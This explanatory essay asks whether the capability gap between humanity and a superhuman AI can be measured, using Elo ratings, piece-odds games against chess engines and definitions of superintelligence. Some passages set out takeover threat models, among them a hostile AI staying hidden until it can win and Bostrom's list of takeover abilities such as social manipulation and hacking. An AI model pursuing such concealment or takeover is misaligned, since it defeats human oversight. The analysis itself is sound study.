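# Can the capability gap between humanity and a superhuman AI be defined and measured?

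## What a measurable gap would have to be

The capability gap between humanity and an AI system is the difference between them in the abilities that affect which would win a specified contest. Interest in it comes mostly from the debate over superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. Some researchers argue that if such a system pursued aims at odds with human survival, people would lose the resulting conflict. Others doubt that the AI's advantage would be so large, or that it would decide the conflict.

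In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that humanity would lose to a superhuman AI. Their main arguments include a comparison with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. On the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they grant that a weaker player cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does, but the winner is easy to predict. They apply the same reasoning to AI systems acting in the world, claiming that the smarter a system is, the harder its steps are to foresee and the more confident one can be that it will reach its goal. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that they call how events unfold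 a "hard call" and humanity's loss an "easy call".

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, quotes his conclusion that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent", which would make the details of the fight hardly worth discussing.

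### Knowing the result without the moves

The reasoning is sound, and Yudkowsky set it out years before the book in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose Garry Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better is a forecast that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. The more probability someone puts on those endings, the better they think Kasparov is. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport.

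Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to isolate the basis for forecasting who will win a game. Before each move by Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, an observer assigns a probability to every legal option. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those same probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about each player's next move, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, it has probably found something the observer missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The forecast of the result must therefore rest on a separate belief as well as the move probabilities, namely that Deep Blue selects moves for how well they win and does so better than the observer can.

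That separate belief includes an estimate of how capable the driver is. *Belief in Intelligence* says the passenger has to know that the driver wants to reach the airport, knows the city, and is a good enough planner to get there. One commenter on the essay compared the situation to a thermostat, which lets anyone predict the temperature of a room without predicting when the heating will come on. That prediction holds only while the heater is powerful enough for the weather. In a hard winter, a small heater can run all night and the room will still be cold in the morning. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing both what a system steers toward and how strong it is relative to whatever opposes it.

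For Kasparov and Stockfish, that knowledge comes from a long record of games, but no such record exists for humanity and a superintelligence. Going from "much smarter" to "wins" therefore requires the premise that the gap is large enough for this particular contest. The chess comparison illustrates that premise but does not establish it. Arbital's article notes that superhuman play is impossible in a very simple, closed domain where people already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can draw against any machine.

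Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to believe the premise. According to AI Frontiers, they argue that even an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people, because it could copy itself almost instantly, coordinate the copies, think faster and work without rest. These arguments are rightly about the size of an advantage, but it is less clear that they are all about intelligence.

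### Ability, means and winning chances

People use "gap" for at least three quantities. A gap in ability is a difference in how well two parties think, plan and learn. A gap in means is a difference in everything they can bring to a contest, including ability, resources, position and allies. A gap in winning chances is the difference between one party's probability of winning and the other's. Much of the argument over the chess comparison comes from switching between these meanings.

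The first difficulty is that ability is hard to measure even before anyone compares two parties. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into prediction and steering, which means bringing about a chosen outcome. Prediction has a principled score, the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Under that rule, a predictor does best by reporting its true probabilities, and the score is the same whether one asks about the sky's colour and the ground's wetness as one question or two. Steering has no such score because success depends on what outcome the party wants. If Alice hates pineapple pizza and Bob loves it, a pineapple pizza on the table is a failure of Alice's steering and a success of Bob's. So anyone who says that one party steers better than another must first specify an outcome,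 which already goes a long way towards describing a contest.

It is also unclear whether ability is a single quantity. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects the idea that AI progresses along one line from narrow skill through human level to superintelligence. It predicts that AI will be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and will make odd errors even where it is strong. Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) replies to the general form of this objection. When a club player declares that intelligence is not a single line, a young woman asks him whether there is then no sense in which he is smarter than a squirrel. The example refutes the claim that minds can never be ranked, but it doesn't show how far apart any two of them are.

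A party with an uneven profile can still win, though. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions in which Stockfish relies on an extra piece that doesn't help it win, and misjudges a draw. Stockfish still easily beats every human opponent. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case, since an AI could also have real blind spots and prevail. It also means a list of things AI does badly is weak evidence about who would win.

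Chess also shows that a vast gap in ability can leave almost no gap in winning chances. titotal has an Elo rating of about 1100, against an estimated 3549 for Stockfish. Differences in Elo ratings predict the scores of games, and this difference implies that titotal would win roughly one game in 1.3 million on equal terms. Their abilities stayed the same, but titotal won about half the time when Stockfish started without its two bishops, and nine games out of ten when it started without its queen.

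titotal does not claim to know how many bishops humanity would have. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that humanity's material advantage would be large, because a rogue AI would begin far behind governments and large companies that do not want to give up their power. It adds that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win a war but did not end up in charge of anything, since their ideas needed a state's resources to take effect. However, titotal concedes that real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the cleverer side.

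A reader of titotal's post made what is probably the best objection to this line of argument. In chess somebody else sets up the board, but a hostile AI that could not yet win would have every reason to stay hidden until it could, and detecting it would itself be a contest of intelligence. If that is right, the AI could use its ability to gain resources before people notice any contest, and a comparison of resources made today may be worthless by the time it matters. The strength of the objection depends on how well AI systems can conceal themselves and how well people can detect them, and the gap between those two abilities is also unknown.

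### Numbers that give order and numbers that give distance

"Far smarter" is a claim about distance, but many numbers that look like distances are only rankings. Which comparisons are meaningful depends on the type of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. On a ratio scale, which needs a true zero, ratios do too.

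Temperature is the usual example. The step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half the step from 100 to 120, and it is still half in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 18 and 36 degrees. Celsius is therefore an interval scale. It is not a ratio scale, because its zero is just the freezing point of water, and a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, those two days are at about 293 and 283, a difference of under four per cent. Formally, a ratio scale *x* keeps its meaning only when multiplied by a positive constant, giving *ax*. An interval scale also allows a constant to be added, giving *ax* + *b*. An ordinal scale allows any increasing function, even one that changes the relative sizes of the gaps, because it records only order.

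People go wrong when they use exam marks to measure gaps in ability. Suppose Alice gets 3 out of 10, Ben 4 and Carla 6. As counts of correct answers, these are ratio numbers, so Carla has twice as many as Alice. As measures of mathematical ability, they give little more than an order. Suppose the examiner adds five questions that Ben and Carla can answer but Alice can't. The marks become 3, 9 and 11 out of 15. Nobody's ability has changed and the order is the same, but the wider gap is now between Alice and Ben instead of between Ben and Carla.

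The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nearly all measures of AI have this defect. Using any such measure requires two inferences, from the score to the thing the test measures, and from that to what people care about. These inferences usually preserve the order of the scores, but they preserve the distances between them only if both links are close to exact. Games are an exception, since being good at chess and tending to win at chess are almost the same thing. Most work is not a match against an opponent, and outscoring another model on a coding test 999 times in 1,000 does not make a model a thousand times better at coding.

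The argument about conflict requires a scale on which a given difference in capability corresponds to a given chance of winning. A ranking is not enough, because it identifies the favourite without showing whether that side would win 55 per cent of the time or every time, and the outcome is easy to predict only in the second case. The scale does not have to support ratios, so nobody has to work out what it would mean for an AI to be ten times as intelligent as humanity, or show that it is.

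### Four requirements

A useful measure of the capability gap must specify the parties and the contest. It must also predict results between parties that have not yet competed, and be available before the contest starts.

A measurable gap has to be between specified parties, and humanity is hard to specify. The human side could be one person, a team, an institution, or all people with all their tools. Understanding AI points out that a person can avoid a lopsided loss to a chess engine by running a second copy of it and playing the moves it recommends, which gives about even chances. On that view, the best AI's opponent is people advised by the second-best AI. The blog Windows on Theory similarly objects to the chess comparison because people in a real conflict would use every tool they had. The AI side also has to be specified, because one program on one server is a different party from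 a million coordinated copies.

The contest needs a starting position and a definition of victory. It also has its own decisiveness, meaning how much an advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. The essay on the missing y-axis notes that the better side wins more reliably in tennis than in football, and luck counts for more in poker than in chess. People disagree about where war or politics would fall. In the discussion of titotal's experiment under *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one commenter argued that the "game of life" is so far beyond human skill that even a small edge in intelligence would probably decide it. Another replied that acting in the world means trying to control chaos, so an edge might show only on average over a very long time, and not in any one limited contest. Both views are coherent, and they give opposite forecasts for the same gap in ability.

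Requiring a measure to predict new results keeps it from being circular. If the only evidence that one party was stronger is that it won, then saying "the stronger party won" adds nothing to the result. A measure is useful when two parties' results against others predict how they will do when they first compete with each other. In chess they mostly do, and a character in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* remarks that this did not have to be so.

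The gap would also have to be measurable before the conflict. A quantity can track victory closely and still be observable only during the fighting, like the willingness of surrounded troops to hold out. A late measurement is still useful for most scientific purposes, but in the conflict that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the losers would have no later chance to use it.

Closed games meet these demands most easily because they have fixed rules, named players and thousands of results. They are the natural place to start looking for a measurable gap, but they are also least like a struggle between humanity and an AI. Tests that both people and AI systems take, matches of one player against a crowd, and forecasting tournaments meet the demands less well than chess but resemble that struggle more closely. War resembles it most, because resources are unequal, information is hidden and allies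 are unreliable, but it offers few repeat matches from which to estimate anyone's rating.

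## Definitions of superintelligence that use no number

The best-known definitions of superintelligence use no scale, so they avoid the problem of scales. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human mental performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel quote both definitions in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, as part of a view of intelligence that they reject.

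### Better at everything

Good's definition rests on dominance. One party dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Good wanted more than that, since his machine has to be far ahead on every intellectual activity, and ahead of whoever is best at it. It has to beat the chess champion at chess and the best mathematician at mathematics, though it doesn't have to beat the two of them working as a team. (Bostrom treats parity with the combined intellect of humanity as a separate, later stage.)

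Good used the word "all" to argue that a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. But the argument only requires the machine to surpass people at designing machines, so it would work equally well if the machine were bad at other activities, such as poetry.

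To see what dominance adds, suppose an AI and the human side take tests of mathematics, programming and negotiation. The AI scores 9, 9 and 3, and the human side scores 5, 5 and 8. If the three tests count equally, the AI leads 7 to 6 on average. If mathematics and programming each get a weight of 0.2 and negotiation gets 0.6, the AI trails 5.4 to 6.8. The order changes with the weights, which reflect someone's opinion of how much each skill matters.

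If negotiation has weight *w*, the AI's overall lead is 4(1 − *w*) − 5*w*, or 4 − 9*w*, because it leads by 4 on each of the other tests and trails by 5 on negotiation. The lead is positive when *w* is below 4/9, about 0.44, and negative when *w* is above it. If the AI had scored 9 in negotiation too, it would lead by 4, 4 and 1. Any weighted average of those numbers is positive, so no choice of weights could put the human side ahead.

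A dominance ranking also does not change when a test's scale changes, because it uses only the order of the scores on each ability. Suppose the examiner adds harder questions to the negotiation test, so that the human side's score rises from 8 to 12 while the AI's stays at 3. The order on every test stays the same, but the equally weighted average now favours the human side, by 7.3 to 7.

Dominance has the drawback of leaving most pairs unranked. If two parties were evenly matched and their results on ten abilities were independent coin tosses, one would dominate the other in only 1 of 512 cases. Real abilities tend to be correlated, which makes dominance more likely, but a single exception still leaves the pair unranked.

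That is presumably why Bostrom wrote "virtually all" and "of interest". His definition describes near-dominance, which is weaker than dominance but still useful. If an AI is 4 points ahead on ninety-nine abilities and 5 points behind on the hundredth, the human side still comes out ahead only when that last ability gets more than 4/9 of the total weight, and equal weighting would give it only 0.01. Giving one ability in a hundred almost half of the weight would be eccentric as a general judgement of intelligence, but it might accurately describe a particular contest, such as a negotiation.

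Bostrom has also used a much looser wording, with "many" rather than "virtually all". AI Myths' *superintelligence is coming soon* quotes him as writing of intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". An AI could meet this definition while trailing people in very important domains, so meeting it would not establish who was ahead overall.

None of these definitions includes a number, but "far" and "greatly" still describe a distance. Neither Good nor Bostrom would call a machine superintelligent if it were only slightly better than every individual human at everything. They don't specify how far ahead it has to be, or on which scale.

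### One capacity in place of intelligence

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) first defines superintelligence using a general measure of intelligence, then tries to do without one. He defines it as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition compares two distances, so it requires at least an interval scale. Chalmers admits that his argument for an intelligence explosion assumes such a scale exists. He also points out that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one.

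His replacement needs only specific capacities that one can compare between systems. The first, *G*, amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more *G* is proportionately better at building systems with still more. His example is programming ability. The second, *H*, is a capacity that people care about for its own sake, such as some kind of reasoning. If people can build a system with more *G* than they have, *G* will keep growing unless something prevents it, and *H* will grow too if the two are correlated in the right way.

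The correlation between *G* and *H* can be quite weak. Chalmers says that *G* "loosely tracks" *H* when, for every level *y* of *H*, there is some level *x* of *G* such that every system above *x* in *G* is above *y* in *H*. A big rise in *G* might therefore bring only a small rise in *H*. In one of his illustrations, multiplying *H* by 100 requires a thousandfold increase in *G*, which would take 73 generations if each generation of machines had ten per cent more *G* than the last.

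This device is clever because it removes the need to weight mathematics against negotiation. *H* can be whatever capacity the argument is about, and Chalmers's list of capacities that people might care about includes making weapons and taking over the world. The device also gives "large enough" a definite meaning, since loose tracking means that for any level of *H*, some level of *G* is sufficient.

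However, it does not specify where that level is or establish that a given pair of capacities loosely track each other. Chalmers calls the strength of these correlations a substantive open question. Abilities that go together in people might not go together in machines, so an explosion in programming ability might not bring the ability to solve social problems, wage war or make peace. He expects enough of the correlations to hold for the result to be interesting, partly because a correlation only has to hold within some type of system that people could build. The correlation could also be indirect, since a brilliant programmer with no gift for diplomacy might still be able to write a program that is good at it.

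The definition needs a small change before anyone can apply it to a conflict. A chance of winning cannot rise above 1, so the condition should be that enough *G* brings the chance as close to 1 as one likes. Some contests, such as noughts and crosses, do not meet this condition. For any other contest, anyone using the definition has to argue that more ability keeps helping.

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

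In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly claims that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Memory is one, and a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. Kelly says people wrongly imagine intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, that runs from small animals up to geniuses and then continues upward without limit. Such a scale should put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus in order of intelligence, but nobody has a measurement that does so.

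Kelly also predicts that no single machine will ever be better than people at everything. Engineers must make trade-offs, so a mind built to do every task will do each one less well than a specialist. He compares this to the industrial revolution. After two hundred years, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but still no single machine beats an average human at everything he or she does.

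Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He left open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but denied that "smarter" would be meaningless if it does. His example was centre field, a baseball position that takes running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every professional centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, so each is a better centre fielder than he is, no matter how much running counts relative to throwing.

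This is dominance again, and it successfully answers the charge of meaninglessness. It is less useful for actual AI systems, because Felten expects people and machines to spend "quite a while" with each better at some aspects of intelligence, and his example doesn't apply during that time. One reader of his post also pointed out that baseball people know the component skills of centre field, while nobody has such a list for intelligence. An incomplete list is a serious problem for a claim of dominance, because the other side may be better at a missing skill.

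If remembering where acorns are buried counts as an ability, as in Kelly's squirrel example, then people do not strictly dominate squirrels. Yet hardly anyone would expect a squirrel to win a conflict with people, so forecasting the winner does not require strict dominance. Kelly's prediction about trade-offs may also matter less than he thinks, because it concerns single machines. The AI side in a conflict could be many specialised systems acting together, and Kelly grants in his industrial comparison that machines as a class can do what no single machine can.

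A more recent paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026), extends the objection to people and argues that human intelligence is not general either. On this view, evolution fitted people for a narrow range of tasks, and they seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other humans, since it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than he does.

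Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had answered that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time, memory or attention, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument seems the stronger one for a contest, where time is limited.

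If human ability covers only a small part of the possible tasks, an AI can overtake people by covering that part, without being general in any broader sense. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence as the field's goal with a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do, and can also do useful things that they can't. This is close to Bostrom's near-dominance, but it replaces present performance with the ability to learn, and "of interest" with "important". Goldfeder and colleagues would judge progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks, but someone would still have to decide which tasks are important.

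### Why one score is arbitrary, and why a blunder proves little

According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, a fair single score for general intelligence would require dividing all mental work into types of task, weighting each type, measuring a system on each, and combining the results. The rule for combining them might have to be complicated, so that even brilliance at one task could not offset incompetence at an important one. The two authors claim that if one such procedure gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different score.

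Their reason is that they take general intelligence to be the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There is no correct way to count kinds of goals or environments, let alone weight them. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and AI researchers have worked for decades on getting machines to do it. Including vision in the same total as verbal puzzles looks odd, but excluding it discards a large part of what most people's minds do. Choosing environments is no easier, because a language model can do nothing on a server in the desert with no power, but a person can do little in the deep sea.

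IQ tests do not solve this. In people, the ability to do such puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities. That would be a fact about one species, and language models can score above the human average without having the rest of the set. (Statistical work on how many dimensions the abilities of AI models have is a separate matter, and depends on results from many models.)

The argument is convincing against a score for intelligence in general. It is weaker against a score for a particular contest, because the weights are then no longer a subjective choice. If Model X and Model Y predict different winners at chess, the players can play to find out which model was wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this by describing general intelligence as always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

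Even so, the result of a contest may not depend on a weighted average. Take again the AI that scores 9, 9 and 3 against 5, 5 and 8. If one outstanding ability is enough to win, the AI is ahead by 9 to 8. If each side is only as strong as its weakest ability, the AI is behind by 3 to 5. A dominant party, meaning one that is at least as good at everything, still cannot fall behind under any rule that never penalises improvement. Near-dominance does not guarantee this, since an AI could lead on ninety-nine abilities and lose because of the hundredth.

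Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to treat every strange AI error as evidence that the system isn't really intelligent. They think the mistake comes from imagining intelligence as a line, on which a system that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle must rank below any person who wouldn't. If abilities are many and only partly connected, the error reveals only one blind spot. People have optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss images with changes too slight for people to see that make an image classifier give the wrong label. Later experiments found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot see, although some critics had taken the errors as proof that the classifiers had learned nothing real.

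They apply the same standard to success. An excellent IQ score does not show that an AI has wide abilities, just as a ridiculous mistake does not show that it lacks them. This is fair as a rule about general intelligence, but a failure that is rare in ordinary use can become common in a contest, because an opponent who discovers it can try to cause it again and again. Its importance there depends on whether the human side can find the weakness and has the means to exploit it.

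### A gap that is large enough

A good reply to all of this is that a forecaster doesn't need a measurement. Someone about to fight a bear can predict the result without a scale of fighting ability. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on their book's website. If a man composes better music than his sister and she writes better novels, it may be hard to call either of them smarter, but if he is better at one thing and she is better at two thousand, it is silly to insist that they are equally smart. They say that nobody has to assign intelligence levels to ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies, because it is enough that AI will eventually surpass people on skills "of immense practical importance".

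The earlier example shows why this can work. The AI's lead was 4 − 9*w*, where *w* was the weight on negotiation. If we are sure that negotiation makes up less than 44 per cent of what decides the contest, we can name the AI as the stronger side without knowing *w* exactly. If we extend the scale and raise the AI's first two scores from 9 to 90, its lead becomes 85 − 90*w*, and it stays ahead unless negotiation has more than 94 per cent of the weight. So a gap is large enough to identify the stronger side when that side is ahead under every weighting that can't be ruled out. Dominance is the extreme case, in which one side is ahead under every possible weighting.

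Put this way, the reply is sound and answers the complaint that the comparison is meaningless, but it relies on knowing something about the contest. Two thousand skills against one sounds overwhelming because counting gives each skill the same weight, and the count depends on how finely one divides them. The sister would still lose a composing competition. "Immense practical importance" has a similar weakness, since the skills that matter most to an economy may not be the ones that decide a conflict. An AI could outdo people at nearly all paid work but trail in the few abilities that would decide a conflict, or be mediocre at most work and lead in those few, so the uncertainty doesn't favour humans.

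The reply also assumes that great strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. If the weakest ability decides a contest, raising two other scores to 90 doesn't help the AI, because its lowest score is still 3. For example, if a plan depends on persuading a guard to open a door, superb engineering may not help an AI that can't persuade him. The AI may find another plan that doesn't involve a guard. How often such substitutes exist is probably the most important thing to know about any real conflict, and nobody has a measure of it.

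Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could usually acquire the abilities it lacks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises his distinction between three forms of superintelligence. One does what a person does but much faster, another consists of many smaller minds working together, and the third can do mental work that people in practice cannot do at all. They are good at different tasks, so they differ in what Bostrom calls "direct reach". But any of them could eventually create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, gives a simpler case in which an AI with strong research skills builds the social skills it lacks. If that is right, an AI's low score in negotiation is only temporary, and it matters much less how heavily negotiation is weighted in an overall score.

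Humanity is the best evidence that an ability like this can exist. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* that people fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than sperm whales, in metal vehicles they designed themselves. Nobody bred them for either. They did it through a general ability to learn and solve problems, which Yudkowsky and Soares admit they cannot define formally or quantify. An observer who had scored early humans against falcons and whales on flying and diving would have badly misjudged what humans would later be able to do.

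But that observer would have been right for a very long time. A swimmer who meets a sperm whale at depth cannot stop to invent the submarine. Kelly makes a related point about science, which he thinks takes more than thought. Reading and reflection alone will not show how cells age, because somebody has to run experiments, and experiments on living things are slow. The appeal to indirect reach therefore works only if the AI fills its gaps before the contest is decided, or can delay the contest until it has. An AI that could stay hidden might be able to delay it, but staying hidden is one of the abilities in question.

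*Superintelligence 8* lists the abilities that Bostrom thinks would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world, including strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and improving its own intelligence. This list is much more useful than "virtually all domains" because it is short enough for people to dispute and partly possible to test. Researchers can give an AI a computer to break into or a technical problem to solve. Strategy, which here means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition, is harder to test because the result depends so much on the opponent.

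## Chess ratings and piece handicaps

Chess ratings are calculated only from results against opponents, so nobody has to list the skills that make a strong player or decide how much each one counts. Chess is therefore the clearest example of a measured gap between people and machines, and of how far such a measurement can be trusted.

### From odds to ratings

The mathematics starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a single positive number called a strength. If player A has strength *a* and player B has strength *b*, then

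chance that A beats B = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The odds that A beats B are therefore *a* to *b*, the ratio of their strengths. If Alice has strength 9 and Ben has strength 3, she wins three games for every one she loses to him, or 75 per cent of their games.

The model can predict games between players who have never met. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, derives it from results against a common opponent. Suppose Alice beats a typical club player 90 per cent of the time, so her odds are 9 to 1, and Ben does so 75 per cent of the time, so his are 3 to 1. Dividing 9 by 3 gives Alice odds of 3 to 1 of beating Ben. This division assumes that no opponent's style gives Alice particular trouble. It also assumes that results are transitive, so if Alice tends to beat Ben and Ben tends to beat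 Carla, Alice must be the favourite against Carla.

Arpad Elo's rating system, which most chess federations use, puts these strengths on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying a player's strength by ten adds 400 points. If the two ratings are *Ra* and *Rb*, then *b*/*a* equals 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*)/400), and the formula becomes

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*)/400))

An expected score counts a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. According to Regan, the constant 400 in the rating formula comes from a convention. The US Chess Federation already called 200 points the width of one class of player, and using 400 gives a player one class above their opponent an expected score of about 0.75.

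After a game, each player's rating changes by a constant *K* times the difference between their actual and expected scores. With *K* at 20, a player rated 200 points below their opponent gains about 15 points for a win and loses about 5 for a defeat. These updates therefore correct ratings that predict results badly, provided the players keep playing each other.

Elo is an interval scale, since only differences between ratings affect the prediction. Ed Felten points out in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* that undoing the logarithm would give a ratio scale with identical predictions. A steady rise in Elo would then look exponential. In chess, "ten times as strong" therefore means only that the odds are ten to one. The distances between ratings have meaning because chess players record how often the better player wins. One of Felten's readers objected that all such numbers are arbitrary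 because the only real fact is who is better than whom, but that would be right only if players recorded nothing except rankings.

### Two very large gaps

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish's rating as 3700 and Magnus Carlsen's 2882 as the highest human rating ever. Under the Elo formula, this 818-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(818/400)), or about 0.009 per game. He would score about one point in 112 games, almost certainly from two draws.

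The rating difference of 2449 points, divided by 400, is 6.12, and 10 to the power 6.12 gives odds of 1.3 million to one against titotal. titotal suspects the real chance is even smaller, and compares it to the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

Regan counts about eleven classes of 200 rating points between an adult beginner and the world champion, and about four more between the champion and the best engines (the usual name for chess programs). Chess thus allows the kind of comparison between distances that Chalmers's mouse definition needs. The best engines are much closer to Carlsen than he is to the beginner, but a four-class gap still makes the champion practically certain to lose a match to them.

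### Why these figures are extrapolations

Nobody has checked these calculations by having Carlsen play 112 games against Stockfish or titotal play a million. A gap can be measured from results only if the weaker side sometimes scores. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes one of the few matches on equal terms in which this happened. Tang, a grandmaster, took 4 points out of 44 from an early version of Leela, an open-source engine. Odds of 40 to 4 correspond to a gap of exactly 400 rating points. If Tang had scored two points fewer, the estimate would have been about 530, and with two more it would have been about 320. The uncertainty increases as the gap grows, because the estimate then depends on a handful of draws.

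People have mostly stopped playing such matches. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) says that for more than twenty years they have been too one-sided to interest anyone. Engines now get their ratings from games against each other. For example, *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), a forum discussion of an engine championship, gives the score of the final as 59 to 41, which corresponds to a gap of about 63 rating points. Such games measure the rating gaps between engines, but not the gap between engines and people. Adding 300 points to every engine's rating would leave every prediction about engine games unchanged, but it would cut Carlsen's expected score from one point in 112 games to one in 625. Only games between people and engines could be used to tell which figure is more accurate.

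Even among people, a rating depends on the pool of players it comes from. In early 2026 a handicap version of Leela played several hundred blitz games (games of a few minutes) against strong human players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) calculates the bot's rating from these games using four different sets of ratings for its opponents. The bot's rating is 2582 on the blitz list of FIDE, the international chess federation, 2614 on FIDE's list for slow games, 2860 on the website Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com, a spread of 454 points.

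Ratings also drift. FIDE's statistician, Jeffrey Sonas, found that its ratings had become much less accurate as predictions, mainly below 2000. On 1 March 2024 FIDE therefore stretched the bottom of its scale upwards, so that 1000 became 1400, 1500 became 1700, and 2000 stayed where it was. A player with a FIDE rating of 1100 went to 1460 overnight. Against an engine at 3549, the formula had given that player odds of 1.3 million to one, and it now gave about 170,000 to one. (titotal's 1100 was itself an online calculator's conversion from Lichess ratings.)

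The formula also treats two draws as equal to a win and a loss, so the expected score doesn't measure how often the weaker player wins. Carlsen's 0.009 could come entirely from draws. This matters when chess stands in for a conflict, where a draw and a defeat may be very different.

The curve seems roughly right for gaps that are large by human standards. ChessBase, a chess news site and software company, has published videos about upsets. *Greatest Olympiad Underdogs* (2026) includes a game in which the loser was rated almost 600 points higher, a gap at which the formula gives the weaker player about one point in 33 games. In *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026), the young Thai player Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn beats the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. These games were chosen because they are exceptions, so they can't show how frequent upsets are. But they show that when two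 people are 600 points or more apart, the weaker one still has a real chance in any single game.

Finally, ratings have a ceiling, because no player can do better than the best move. To show this, Felten supposes that Alice makes an inferior move one time in a hundred and that her games last fifty moves. She errs about once every two games, so she plays at least half of her games perfectly. Against an opponent who never errs, she draws those games and scores at least 25 per cent overall, even if she loses all the others. By the rating formula, she is then at most 200 points behind. So a player with a low enough error rate must be close to the maximum rating.

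In 2018 Felten reported an estimate by Regan that put the ceiling on chess ratings near 3600, and Felten expected engines to level off within a few years. People now quote 3700 for Stockfish, so either the estimate was too low or the two numbers are on different scales. A ceiling must still exist, and it limits how far any machine can be ahead of Carlsen at ordinary chess. But this limit comes from the game of chess, so we can't infer from it how far a machine could surpass humans in science or war.

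### Measuring the gap in pieces

Handicaps help measure the gap when humans score very few points in normal games. If the stronger player starts with enough material removed to make the score about even, every game is informative, and we can learn more from twenty games than from a thousand lopsided ones. Chess players call this giving odds. In a match "at knight odds", the stronger player starts without a knight.

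titotal used this method against Stockfish 14 at the highest level Lichess offers. The even score at odds of two bishops came from four games. A missing rook was a much smaller help than the bishops or the queen. titotal lost about twenty games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about thirty more to get a win, so the winning rate was around 2 per cent.

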